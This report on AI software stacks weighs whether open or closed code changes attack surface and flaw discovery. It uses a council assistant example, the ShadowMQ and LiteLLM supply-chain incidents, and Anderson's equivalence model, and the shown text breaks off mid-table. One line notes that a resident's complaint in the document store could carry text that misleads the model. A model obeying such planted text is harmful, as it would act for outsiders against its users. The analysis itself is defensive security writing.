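# Open and closed software stacks for AI: attack surface, repairability and the defence of open systems

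## The layers of an AI system and what can be open or closed in each

An AI software stack is all the software an AI system runs on, from the drivers that operate its chips to the application its users see, plus the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Different organisations make different parts of the stack. Some publish their part so that anyone may read and change it. Others ship a finished program without its source code, or keep the program on their own machines and answer requests over a network. This choice matters for security because it affects both the attack surface (the ways an attacker can put data or commands into a system, or get data out) and the repair loop (the cycle from noticing a fault to checking that the installed fix works).

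Organisations now judge that choice differently. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, told its staff to make every source code repository private by default from 11 May 2026 because of concern about AI models, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of models that anyone can download, appeared ten weeks later and had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Some signatories have a commercial interest in open models. NVIDIA, for example, gains from every additional model that needs its chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. Anthropic, the most visible sceptic, also has a commercial interest, since it sells closed models. However, NHS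 England was closing ordinary program code, while the letter concerned model weights, which are a different layer of the stack.

### An assistant, from the chip to the screen

Imagine a county council that offers its 2,000 employees an AI assistant. Employees type questions into a web page, and the assistant can search the council's documents and open tickets with the IT department. Most requests go over the network to a closed model, Anthropic's Claude. Requests that contain residents' records stay in the building, where an open-weight model handles them on a server with NVIDIA chips.

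At the lowest level of that server, firmware (software that runs on the chip itself) manages the chip's basic functions, and a driver lets the operating system send work to the chip. NVIDIA's Linux driver is part open and part closed. Its kernel modules, which run inside the core of the operating system, come in an open and a proprietary version. According to NVIDIA's driver documentation, the open version is the default, and chips of the Blackwell generation and later work only with that version. A council with much older chips, from the Maxwell, Pascal or Volta generations, should keep the proprietary driver, according to NVIDIA's account of the move to the open version.

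The rest of the driver is the same closed code in either case, and the firmware is closed too. *Open Source?* (cypherpunks2, 2025), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN.net, describes how NVIDIA moved low-level management code out of the driver and into a binary file that runs on a small processor inside the chip. The comment is pseudonymous, but NVIDIA's documentation does refer to firmware on that processor. An engineer who reads the open modules therefore sees only a middle layer, with closed code above and below it, and an engineer who rebuilds them must still match them to the same version of NVIDIA's installer.

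Numerical libraries do the arithmetic, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers. On NVIDIA chips they are part of CUDA, the company's programming platform. When NVIDIA first published the kernel modules in 2022, it stated that CUDA's driver components remained closed and would still ship as prebuilt files. AMD, its main American rival, publishes the source of most of its equivalent, ROCm. Switching between them is expensive. *Untangling AI Openness*, a law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), observes that developers who want NVIDIA's hardware have in effect no alternative to CUDA, and that systems engineered around it are hard to move.

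A training framework gives programmers the building blocks to define a model and adjust its weights. The most common is PyTorch, which Meta developed, released as open source and gave to the Linux Foundation in 2022. The code that a laboratory writes on top of it, which contains the recipe for a specific model, is generally closed, as Anthropic's is for Claude. The council trains nothing from scratch, but PyTorch is still installed on its server because many inference servers depend on it.

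The inference server is the program that loads a model and answers requests to it. The council uses vLLM, an open-source project that began at the University of California, Berkeley. Anthropic runs its own serving software for Claude, which outsiders never see. The weights a server loads may be public, as with DeepSeek's V4, or may never leave the vendor, as with Claude.

A gateway sits between the models and the rest of the system. It holds the passwords for each model service, checks which employee may use which model, keeps logs and routes each request. For the council, the gateway keeps residents' records away from the outside service, so a mistake in it is serious. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that an organisation can install itself, while OpenRouter offers a similar function as a hosted service.

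A chat model only produces text. The agent harness turns some of that text into actions. When the model's output contains a request to search the document store, for example, the harness runs the search and feeds the result back. Goose, from the payments company Block, is an open-source harness, and Anthropic's Claude Code is a closed one. Many harnesses connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic. Red Hat, which sells open-source software, argues that public debate focuses on models although harnesses, sandboxes (enclosures that limit what a program can touch) and applications are ordinary software engineering. That description seems right, but it does not by itself establish Red Hat's further claim that open versions of these parts will be the most secure.

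The last layer is the application, which consists of the web page and the program behind it. Nobel and colleagues place Open WebUI, a chat interface that organisations can host themselves, at the open end of this layer. OpenAI's ChatGPT application is closed. They also note that two systems with identical weights can behave very differently because their applications differ.

The council's assistant thus combines open and closed layers. Employees reach a closed model through an open interface, an open gateway and a client library that Anthropic publishes as open source. The council's open-weight model depends on closed CUDA libraries and closed firmware. Commercial products also mix the layers. Quartz (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4, an open-weight Chinese model, runs on Huawei's Ascend chips and works with Claude Code, a closed American harness. Huawei adapted its own numerical software,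 CANN, to make the chips work with the model. The South China Morning Post describes CANN as Huawei's equivalent to CUDA.

### Open source, open weights and access over a network

People use "open" for arrangements that give an outsider quite different powers.

| What the outsider gets | Read | Run | Change | Redistribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source component | All the source code | On any suitable machine | Yes | Yes, on the licence's terms |
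| Open-weight model | The weights, seldom the training data or training code | On the outsider's own hardware | By further training | Depends on the licence |
| Closed program, installed locally | Documentation | On the outsider's own machine | Settings only | Usually no |
| Closed service over a network | Its answers and whatever the vendor publishes | Only on the vendor's machines | Only options the vendor offers | No |

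Permissive open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache, require little beyond credit to the original authors. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, require anyone who distributes a modified version to offer it on the same terms. Some companies publish "source-available" code, which anyone may read but nobody may modify or sell without permission. With closed software, the customer gets only compiled files. *Unbundling AI Openness*, an earlier draft of the article by Nobel and colleagues, describes these as something users can run but not examine or alter. With time and skill, specialists can still recover part of the logic from a compiled file.

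Weights are hard to classify as open or closed. Anyone can open a published weights file, but its billions of numbers reveal very little about why the model answers as it does. Further training can change the model's behaviour, but nobody can rebuild it from scratch without its training data and code, which are rarely released with the weights. Nobel and colleagues surveyed ten prominent models, mostly from 2025. Six had public weights, but the developers of five of those kept both the training data and the training code private. The sixth, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, had open training code and partly open data.

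Licence terms also vary. DeepSeek allows any modification of its earlier model R1, including using its outputs to train other models. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires a company with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate separately, and an attached policy prohibits a list of uses. A council would never reach that user threshold, but it would have to check its intended use against the policy.

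Users can do the least with a model they reach over a network. The council sends text to Claude and receives text back, but it cannot copy the model, inspect it, or keep using a version that Anthropic has withdrawn. The vendor decides how much else the council can learn. Anthropic and xAI publish their system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's text, while OpenAI and Google treat theirs as proprietary. Outsiders could not consult continuing audit logs and performance records for any of the ten models in the survey, including those with public weights.

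### Why "open or closed" is the wrong question

Nobel and colleagues divide an AI system into eight components: compute, data, source code, model weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, applications, and human labour. Each has its own range from open to closed, which they call "differential openness". They think the habit of asking whether a whole system is open comes from open-source software, and that comparing AI systems to such software is misleading.

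Access to the source code was most of what mattered in opening an ordinary program, but an AI model's behaviour depends largely on weights that no programmer wrote. The motives for openness also differ. The open-source movement saw itself as serving the public, whatever its corporate contributors wanted, whereas Meta, according to the article, gave Llama away partly to weaken rivals who charge for access. A single developer could make a program open source, but chip designers, data owners, model laboratories and application builders each control only part of an AI system.

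Their point about dependence between layers matters most for security. An open-weight model that can run only on a few proprietary clusters remains subject to whoever owns those clusters, and an open application built on a closed model service inherits that service's limits. The council can rewrite its entire web page but has no way to find out why Claude mishandled a request. If a fault in CUDA corrupts its local model's answers, the council has to wait for NVIDIA to fix it.

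By one account, relying on a single label has already led lawmakers to be both too strict and too lenient with open models. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed duties after release that no developer of an open-weight frontier model could meet, since nobody can update copies that others have downloaded. The EU's AI Act, on this reading, favours certain models with open weights without requiring disclosure of the training data or fine-tuning methods that an outsider would need to understand them.

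The taxonomy has limits for a reader interested in security. It was designed for policy, and parts of it (electricity supply, visas, non-compete clauses) contain no faults that anyone could patch. Once a specific flaw turns up in a specific component, the question also becomes nearly binary again, because the council either can or cannot read and change the faulty code. But the article shifts the question from the whole system to each component, and the answer for vLLM differs from the answer for CUDA, though both run on the same server.

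### Flaws, fixes and the words for them

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not allow. Suppose the council's inference server mishandles certain damaged image files, so that anyone who sends one can run commands on the machine. A file that does this is an exploit. A vulnerability can exist for years before anyone writes an exploit for it.

A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. vLLM's maintainers, who review changes and release versions, publish the patch, and the council then has to install it. Anthropic patches Claude's servers itself, so the council has nothing to install and often has no way of knowing that anything was wrong.

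One flawed component may be part of hundreds of products, so defenders need a common name for each flaw. They get it from a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, an entry in a public catalogue with an identifying number, a short description and the affected product. The record does not repair the flaw, and a flaw without a record can do just as much damage.

A zero-day is a flaw that its maker does not yet know of and so has had zero days to fix. An N-day is a flaw that someone has disclosed or fixed but that users have not yet patched everywhere. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses one kind of N-day. Nisimi searches for "backport gaps", security fixes that a project has added to its main branch, the working copy developers change, but has left out of a released version. Anyone can read such a fix, while people who install the released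 version still run the flawed code. Bressers says this kind of search used to be very hard and is now very easy.

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw reports it privately to the maker and publishes the details only after a fix or an agreed delay. During this delay, called an embargo, those who know about the flaw keep it secret. Someone must be available to receive the report, so the UK government's guidance *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* (2026) asks every team that publishes code to name a security contact, explain how to report a vulnerability and have a process for sorting incoming reports. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so embargoes protect users less than they did and projects need to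 patch and release faster.

Those who close their software argue that AI can search published code systematically for flaws. Pumfleet makes this case for a scheduling company in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* (2026), where he says openness now resembles handing attackers "the blueprints to the vault". Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei adds, according to Axios, that nobody can revoke or update a model's weights after release. Those who stay open answer, in line with the UK guidance, that publishing code does not create its weaknesses and gives attackers only a modest advantage, whereas closing it cuts off outside scrutiny and can make repairs seem less urgent.

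## What an attack surface is and how much of it closing removes

Organisations that close their software often say this reduces its attack surface. Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the term informally to compare versions of Windows, and Manadhata and Wing (2011) later defined it mathematically in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*. Under that definition, hiding a program's source code removes nothing from its attack surface. Moving a model to a vendor's servers removes some parts of the customer's attack surface and adds others.

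### The definition

A program exchanges data with its environment, which consists of its users, other programs and stored files. Manadhata and Wing call any routine in the program that receives data from outside an entry point, and any routine that sends data out an exit point. Routines that do so indirectly also count, such as a password check that gets its data from the login page. Channels are the means of connecting to the program, such as network ports. Untrusted data items are stored data, such as files and database records, that both the program and an attacker can use. The program's attack surface in a given environment is the triple ⟨M, C, I⟩, where M is the set of entry and exit points, C the set of channels and I the set of untrusted data items.

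One surface is larger than another only if it contains everything in the other, in all three sets, plus at least one more item. Manadhata and Wing prove that, other things being equal, the system with the larger surface is open to every potential attack on the other system and at least one more. This is because any sequence of actions possible against the system with the smaller surface is also possible against the other, and the extra item allows a sequence that is possible only against the system with the larger surface. The result applies only to similar systems in the same environment, such as two mail servers or two versions of one program.

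In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) divide the damage each item allows by the effort it takes to use, because a plain count would treat a harmless routine like a dangerous one. For a routine, damage depends on the privileges it runs with, and effort depends on the access rights an attacker must first acquire. On their scale, a routine with full control of the machine (5) scores 5 if it needs no login (1) and 5/3, or about 1.7, if it needs one (3). They add up the scores separately for routines, channels and data, so each system gets three totals.

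They tried this on two open-source mail servers, Courier and Cyrus. Cyrus scored worse on channels (3.25 against 2.25) because it opened an extra network port, while Courier scored worse on routines (522 against 384). The counts and weights published for Courier's routines add up to only about 474, but that is still higher than Cyrus's total. Their comparison of two file-transfer servers was less robust, because widening or narrowing the gaps between the weights could reverse the order. They acknowledge that the choice of weights is subjective. Of the 20 system administrators they surveyed, 70% agreed that the ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use an item.

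A large attack surface lets attackers exploit whatever flaws a program has more easily and to greater effect, but it does not mean that the program has many flaws.

### Reach, read and trust

Arguments about open and closed AI software tend to confuse three things. The first is the attack surface, the parts of a system that attackers can reach. The second is how much of the system's code and documentation they can read, which may help them find flaws. The third is the owner's trust in the people who supply the system's parts, so an attacker who compromises a supplier may not need to attack the owner directly.

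In the metric, effort means only access rights, so an attacker faces the same surface with or without the source code. Real attackers also spend time looking for flaws, and whether code is safer when they can't read it is a separate question, but hiding a program's source code does not close its open ports.

The Sasser worm used a flaw in an interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Manadhata and colleagues note that the worm did not affect Windows Server 2003, where Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators. All three versions were closed source, so the restriction on access made the difference.

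The metric accounts poorly for attacks that exploit trust. It counts program files and libraries as data items, and it gives a file that only an administrator can change the lowest weight, one fifth, because an attacker would first have to gain an administrator's rights. In a supply-chain attack, the administrator installs the attacker's file as a routine update, so the attacker doesn't have to gain those rights first.

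### The council's assistant, worked twice

The council's assistant from the previous section could send every request either to Anthropic's hosted Claude or to an open-weight model that vLLM serves on the council's own machine. The web page, gateway, harness, document store and ticket system are the same in both cases. The weights below are illustrative, on a scale from 1 to 5. Nobody has measured this system, and another engineer could reasonably choose different numbers.

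| Where data enters or leaves | Damage | Effort | Ratio | Hosted model | Self-hosted stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat page, behind an employee login | 2 | 3 | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Documents the assistant searches, some of them written by outsiders | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Ticket system that the harness calls | 2 | 3 | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Gateway's administration page | 5 | 4 | 1.3 | Yes | Yes |
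| Connection to the vendor, which needs a secret key | 3 | 4 | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| Copies of questions, documents and logs at the vendor | 4 | 5 | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| Inference server's port, reachable only inside the council | 5 | 4 | 1.3 | No | Yes |
| Connections between the inference server's own processes | 5 | 4 | 1.3 | No | Yes |
| Downloaded file of model weights | 4 | 5 | 0.8 | No | Yes |

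Each version has items that the other lacks, so neither surface contains the other, and by the formal definition neither is larger. The environment also differs, because the model is part of the council's system when self-hosted and part of its surroundings when hosted. Any claim that the hosted version has the smaller surface therefore depends on the weights given to the items. With the weights used here, the self-hosted items are somewhat heavier. But the heaviest item, the document store, is the same in both versions, and a resident's emailed complaint stored there could contain text that misleads the model.

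Most of the attack surface that leaves the council's building still exists at Anthropic, which also needs an inference server, connections between its processes, chips and drivers, and has to keep them all patched. Its service accepts requests over the internet from anyone with an account, a far larger group than the council's staff. Using the hosted model does remove the risk that the council misconfigures its own server. If the council ran its own server and a technician opened the port to the internet without a password, effort for the inference server's row would fall from 4 to 1 and its ratio would rise from 1.3 to 5, the highest in the table.

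In the hosted version, residents' data and the council's access key now leave the building, and the vendor may keep logs that the council cannot inspect or delete itself. The vendor is also a shared target, so a single break-in there could expose a thousand councils at once. If each council ran its own server, an attacker would have to break into each one, although a flaw common to all of them would make that much easier. The metric does not measure this concentration of risk. Its damage scores cover technical effects on one system and leave out financial and other business losses, and the metric includes no assumptions about how capable or determined the attackers are.

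The choice also changes whom the council has to trust. With the hosted model, it relies on Anthropic for the whole serving stack, including suppliers whose names it may never learn. With its own server, it relies on the maintainers of vLLM, PyTorch and many smaller packages. The council can at least see which packages it depends on, but somebody has to monitor them.

### Copied code and unguarded servers

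The self-hosted rows have real examples. Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks, found the same serious flaw in several inference servers and named the pattern ShadowMQ. Oligo first found it in 2024 in Meta's Llama Stack, which accepted data over an unauthenticated network connection and decoded it with a Python function that can run code hidden in the data. Anyone who could reach the connection could take over the machine. Meta replaced the function, but Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server.

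Programmers had copied the vulnerable code from one project to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang opened with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed from both projects. vLLM, NVIDIA and Modular fixed their versions in May and June 2025. When Oligo published its account in November 2025, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable. The Hacker News (2025) lists two severity scores for the original flaw in Meta's code, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10, so professional assessors can disagree on weights, just as people filling in the council's table can.

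Open code made the copying easy, but it also let Oligo trace the copies from project to project, which an outsider could hardly have done across closed programs. A closed service may also contain such a flaw. According to Oligo, SGLang's own list of adopters includes xAI, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's AWS, so a customer who pays for a hosted model may unknowingly rely on the same open inference server.

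Oligo also found thousands of connections of this type open to the public internet, some clearly belonging to working inference servers. It identified the connections by the greeting they send, so they may not all have run the vulnerable code.

Better counts exist for Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. For *Silent Brothers*, the security company SentinelOne worked with Censys, which maps the internet, to look for Ollama servers that anyone could reach. They found 175,000 in 130 countries over 293 days, and about half could run code or call other services, as Arghire (2026) reported in *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*. About 23,000 of the 175,000 servers accounted for most of the activity.

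Other counts are much lower. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) found about 25,000 Ollama servers in April 2026 by searching Shodan, a catalogue of devices connected to the internet. The networking company Cisco counted 1,139 in September 2025, using what insecurestack describes as the same method. A twentyfold rise in seven months is hard to believe, because SentinelOne's long scan probably overlapped with Cisco's count and found far more. SentinelOne's figure of 175,000 includes every machine that appeared at any time in 293 days, many of them perhaps home computers that were online briefly. Its busy core of 23,000 is close to insecurestack's total, so the number of servers online at any one time is most plausibly in the low tens of thousands.

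None of these owners had to leave the server open. Ollama's published source code did not expose them either, since a closed program with the same settings would have been just as reachable. But tens of thousands of people who run their own models evidently make this mistake, which people who rent a hosted model cannot make.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

In March 2026 attackers reached users of the open-source gateway LiteLLM through a chain of trusted suppliers. The chain started with Trivy, an open-source scanner that developers run to find known flaws in their software. Aqua Security maintains Trivy and uses a modified copy in a commercial product.

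Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that in late February attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system and stole an access token. Aqua disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used those to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a companion component to malicious code, so automated systems received that code when they requested versions they had used for years. The malicious component stole passwords before running the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

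LiteLLM ran Trivy as a security check on its own code. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by the heads of the company behind LiteLLM, describes three weaknesses that let the attackers get from Trivy to LiteLLM. The scan ran in the same environment as the steps that publish new releases, that environment held long-lasting publishing credentials, and the build system fetched Trivy without specifying an exact version. Dholakia and Jaff believe that the compromised scanner read the credentials and that the attackers used them on 24 March to upload two malicious LiteLLM versions to PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install packages.

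The attackers never changed LiteLLM's public source code, so reviewing all of it that morning would have revealed nothing wrong. The package on PyPI no longer matched that source. The malicious versions searched each machine for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, and a gateway that holds the keys to several model services is a good place to find them.

Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis by an AI research company that uses the package, gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are more credible because a malicious version was still available 79 minutes after the first upload, longer than the other two estimates allow. The upload came at 10:39 UTC, and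 FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), a log of the discovery, records that an engineer there could still download a malicious version at 11:58. The engineer emailed PyPI at that time, which matches the delay PyPI reports between the upload and its first warning.

That engineer had not chosen to install LiteLLM. A code editor plugin depended on it and installed it as one of a set of 77 packages. A bug in the malware made it keep starting copies of itself until about 11,000 processes had frozen the laptop. Better-written malware would probably have gone unnoticed for longer. The engineer investigated with Claude Code, which at first attributed the problem to ordinary activity by its own tools rather than malware, then identified the package as malicious at 11:40. According to FutureSearch, hundreds of bots then flooded the public GitHub discussion of the problem. PyPI received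 13 user reports in all and withdrew the malicious versions about an hour after the first report.

Exposure depended mainly on how people installed the package. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. FutureSearch examined 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that 88% would have accepted the malicious versions. LiteLLM says that users of its official container image (a ready-made bundle of the program and its dependencies) were safe because the image specifies exact versions, and that customers of its hosted service were also safe. The number of victims is unknown, since download counts include automated systems that can download the same package many times a day.

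Suppose the council uses LiteLLM as its gateway. Installing the official image would have protected it, but buying a closed model would not have, because both versions of the assistant include the gateway. PyPI recommends that users wait a few days before accepting new versions, except for security fixes. Signing and isolation are further defences that leave the code open.

### Failures at closed vendors

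Aqua reports that its commercial product was unaffected. Aqua has a commercial interest in saying so, but its explanation is plausible. The product has its own build system and credentials, and Aqua adopts new Trivy code only after a delay and a security review. These precautions don't depend on keeping source code secret, and a careful user of open-source Trivy could do much the same. Separation was incomplete elsewhere in the company, and on 22 March the attackers regained access and published some of Aqua's internal repositories.

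The most prominent known victim of the LiteLLM compromise was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for the closed AI laboratories OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected companies (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) listed it as the first confirmed victim to come forward. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code, and Mercor did not answer questions about that claim. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The laboratories had kept their training methods closed, but they had shared some of them with Mercor, which relied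 on LiteLLM.

Closed vendors have also leaked information without being attacked. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic published a version of Claude Code that included a file from which anyone could reconstruct the program's source. Anthropic attributed this to a packaging mistake and said that no customer data or credentials were exposed. The leak let attackers read the source, but it did not open a new port or give anyone new access rights, so the program's attack surface did not change.

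An incident at OpenAI in March 2023 was worse for customers, though far fewer people could read the exposed data. A bug in an open-source library that ChatGPT used showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the bug might also have revealed payment details of about 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. Those subscribers had no inference server to misconfigure, but they shared a service with millions of strangers, and it contained an open-source component they could not see.

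One example from outside AI is MOVEit, a closed file-transfer program that customers ran on their own machines. In 2023 a criminal group used a flaw in it to break into hundreds of organisations, and Nolan puts the number of people affected at nearly 100 million. MOVEit's customers had the burdens of self-hosting but could not read or repair the code.

These cases do not provide a failure rate that can be compared with the rate for open software. Researchers can scan the internet for Ollama servers and trace copied code through public repositories. They cannot do either inside Anthropic's or OpenAI's data centres, and they learn of most failures there only if the company, an attacker or a regulator makes them public. This is partly why the list of known problems is longer for open AI software.

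### Hosting, closing and the build system

The claim that closed software has a smaller attack surface is true only of hosting, and only from the customer's side. A council that rents a model has fewer ports, packages and machines to guard, and judging by the Ollama counts, many small operators guard theirs badly. For an organisation without a security team, this may be reason enough to rent. But a provider can also serve an open-weight model with vLLM, and the council would have just as little to guard. If the council instead installed a closed inference server in its own basement, it would have to guard that server's ports.

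Closing source code can remove one set of entry points, those in the build system. A public repository often accepts proposed changes from strangers, and some projects run automated steps as soon as a proposal arrives. PyPI warns that attackers have inserted commands into these steps through text as minor as a proposal's title. A private repository shuts strangers out of this process. A project can remove the same entry points and give up less by keeping its code readable but no longer running those steps for strangers.

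Outsiders can no longer read the code in NHS England's private repositories or propose changes to it, so they can't exploit any weakness in how NHS England handled their proposals. But its public websites still accept the same requests from the same people.

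## Does hiding the code protect it?

Hiding a program's source code leaves its attack surface unchanged, but it could still make flaws harder to find. Security engineers tend to dismiss this protection as "security by obscurity", and they usually cite Kerckhoffs's principle, an 1883 rule that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. One was that the system should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble, so only the key, which users choose and can change, has to stay secret. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, extends this into a wider rule that a system should have few secrets, each easy for its owner to replace, because any secret is a possible point of failure.

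By that standard, source code is a poor secret. If someone steals the council's access key for Claude, the council can cancel it and issue a new one within minutes. A vendor whose source code leaks would have to rewrite the program to have secret code again.

Kerckhoffs asked that a design stay secure even when it is known, but publishing a design doesn't always help. *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity* (Schneier, 2002) explains that publication helps under two conditions. Enough outsiders must be able and willing to examine the design, and others on the same side must be building similar systems, so that they can learn from its mistakes. Ciphers meet both conditions, and Schneier could not think of any cryptographic system developed in secret that proved free of flaws once outsiders saw it. Missile guidance fails the second condition because few allies could use the information, while enemies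 could. Inference servers seem to meet both. Many companies employ people who can read the code, and the whole field could learn from the flaw that Oligo Security traced from Meta's server into several others.

In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) draw lessons for AI developers from this history. They concede that if a vendor has taken every known precaution, hiding the design can technically add protection, because attackers must first figure out how the system works. But they object to relying on secrecy because it gives vendors false confidence and, in their reading of decades of experience, indirectly weakens the systems.

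They think several habits from computer security apply to AI. Security engineers state which threats a system does not withstand, while AI researchers mostly state what their systems do well. Security researchers have also slowly gained accepted ways to report flaws, but the terms of service of many AI products still forbid or discourage the testing that would find such flaws.

The analogy also fails in other ways. An ordinary program's design is separate from the private data it processes, but a model's behaviour comes from its training data, so full disclosure may expose the people in that data. People can also game the measures a model is trained to score well on if the developer publishes them, and Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel to this problem in security. The lessons therefore apply better to the council's gateway and inference server, which are ordinary software, than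 to the weights.

### Anderson's equivalence result

Hiding code slows down both attackers and the outsiders who would have reported flaws. Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, shows in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* that these two effects cancel exactly under idealised conditions. He first set out the result in 2002 in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*.

Suppose a program has many flaws, and each hour of random testing triggers a given flaw with a small probability r. The flaw survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−rt), so on average it still adds r·e^(−rt) to the program's failure rate. Testers have probably found the flaws that appear often, and very rare flaws add almost nothing. Most of the remaining failures come from flaws that appear roughly once every t hours.

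To add up these contributions, one has to know how common each kind of flaw is. Using an argument borrowed from thermodynamics, Anderson finds that the density of flaws with rate r is about K/r, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. This means that equally many flaws fall in every tenfold range: as many show up once every 100 to 1,000 hours as once every 1,000 to 10,000. The total failure rate is then

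∫ (K/r) · r·e^(−rt) dr = K ∫ e^(−rt) dr = K/t.

Doubling the testing roughly halves the failure rate, provided testers have run many more tests than there were flaws to begin with but have tried only a small share of the possible inputs.

Suppose that without the source code, everyone needs λ times as long to find a flaw. In t hours, testers then remove only as many flaws as they would have in t/λ hours with the source, which leaves a failure rate of K ÷ (t/λ), or λK/t, for anyone who can read the code. But attackers can't read it, so they find flaws at 1/λ of that rate, which is K/t, the same as if everyone had the source.

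If K = 1, λ = 5 and the software has had 10,000 hours of testing, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw in open code. If the code is closed, the same testing is equivalent to only 2,000 hours. An attacker with the source would then need 2,000 hours, but one without it needs five times as long, or 10,000. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software.

### Where the balance tips

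Anderson's result is useful because it identifies the conditions that have to fail before either open or closed systems gain a security advantage. He never claimed that the two are equally secure in practice.

For a software company, the most important of these conditions is that nobody tests with the source code, which is unrealistic because the vendor can always read its own. Suppose the vendor tests for 10,000 hours with the source and outsiders add another 10,000, with K and λ as before. If the code is open, all 20,000 hours count in full and an attacker needs 20,000 hours per flaw. If it is closed, the outsiders' hours count as only 2,000, for a total of 12,000, but the attacker is five times slower and so needs 60,000 hours per flaw, three times as many as with open code.

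If the closed code then leaks, the attacker needs only 12,000 hours, fewer than if the code had been open all along. This is the risk that worried Kerckhoffs. Closed code also loses its advantage if publication attracts enough outside testing. If the vendor tests for A hours, opening the code is better once outsiders add more than (λ − 1) × A hours, which is 40,000 here. Whether outsiders put in close to that much time is an empirical question.

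Anderson thinks the vendor's head start matters little, because a large commercial product may have dozens of paid testers but tens of thousands of outside ones, whose total effort soon far exceeds the vendor's own. This seems right for ordinary crashes but is less convincing for security flaws, since most users of a trial version never try to break in, and Anderson himself notes that hostile testers are much more effective.

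Closing the source may also slow attackers and defenders by different amounts. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can search Linux's source to see whether it applies, but outsiders need laborious experiments to check Windows. That may give Microsoft more time to respond. The difference is larger for a hosted service, where the vendor has the source and the attacker doesn't have the compiled program.

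People also don't search for bugs at random. Experienced testers concentrate on recently added code, where most bugs are, and Anderson thinks source access gives attackers a real advantage by making new code easy to spot. Volunteers prefer to fix what annoys them, so a dull but important driver may get less attention from them than from an enemy government. Obscure systems can be neglected too. The security processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs were sold for about 20 years with little outside scrutiny. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology lost most of its value.

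Testing reduces the failure rate only if somebody fixes the bugs that testers find. Anderson cites evidence that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating system the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's team warned another vendor about a flaw, and the vendor spent the entire grace period before publication arguing over which department was to blame. Open projects can ignore reports too, but when the code is hidden, fewer people know about the delay, so it is less embarrassing.

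### One flaw among a million

The equivalence result is about how often attackers find a bug. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson considers whether the defender finds the same bug first. His example is a product with 1,000,000 bugs, each of which appears once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, an attacker with a day job, tests for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the British Army's computers, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10,000,000 hours for testing.

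Testing turns up one of the bugs about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one in a year. Brian does ten thousand times as much testing and finds about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that he has missed the one Paddy found. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, both ten times too high for the hours stated.)

Anderson saw some ways to reduce Paddy's advantage over Brian. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs 100 times as much effort, though still far less than Brian. A better compiler might remove a whole class of bugs. Engineers could also make the security-critical part small enough to check completely, though he thought this commercially unlikely.

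Cheap automated bug-finding changes the numbers in a way Anderson didn't consider in 2001. Suppose AI multiplies the attacker's and the defender's testing by the same factor for a year.

| Speed of search | Bugs Paddy finds | Share of all bugs Brian finds | Paddy's bugs that Brian has missed |
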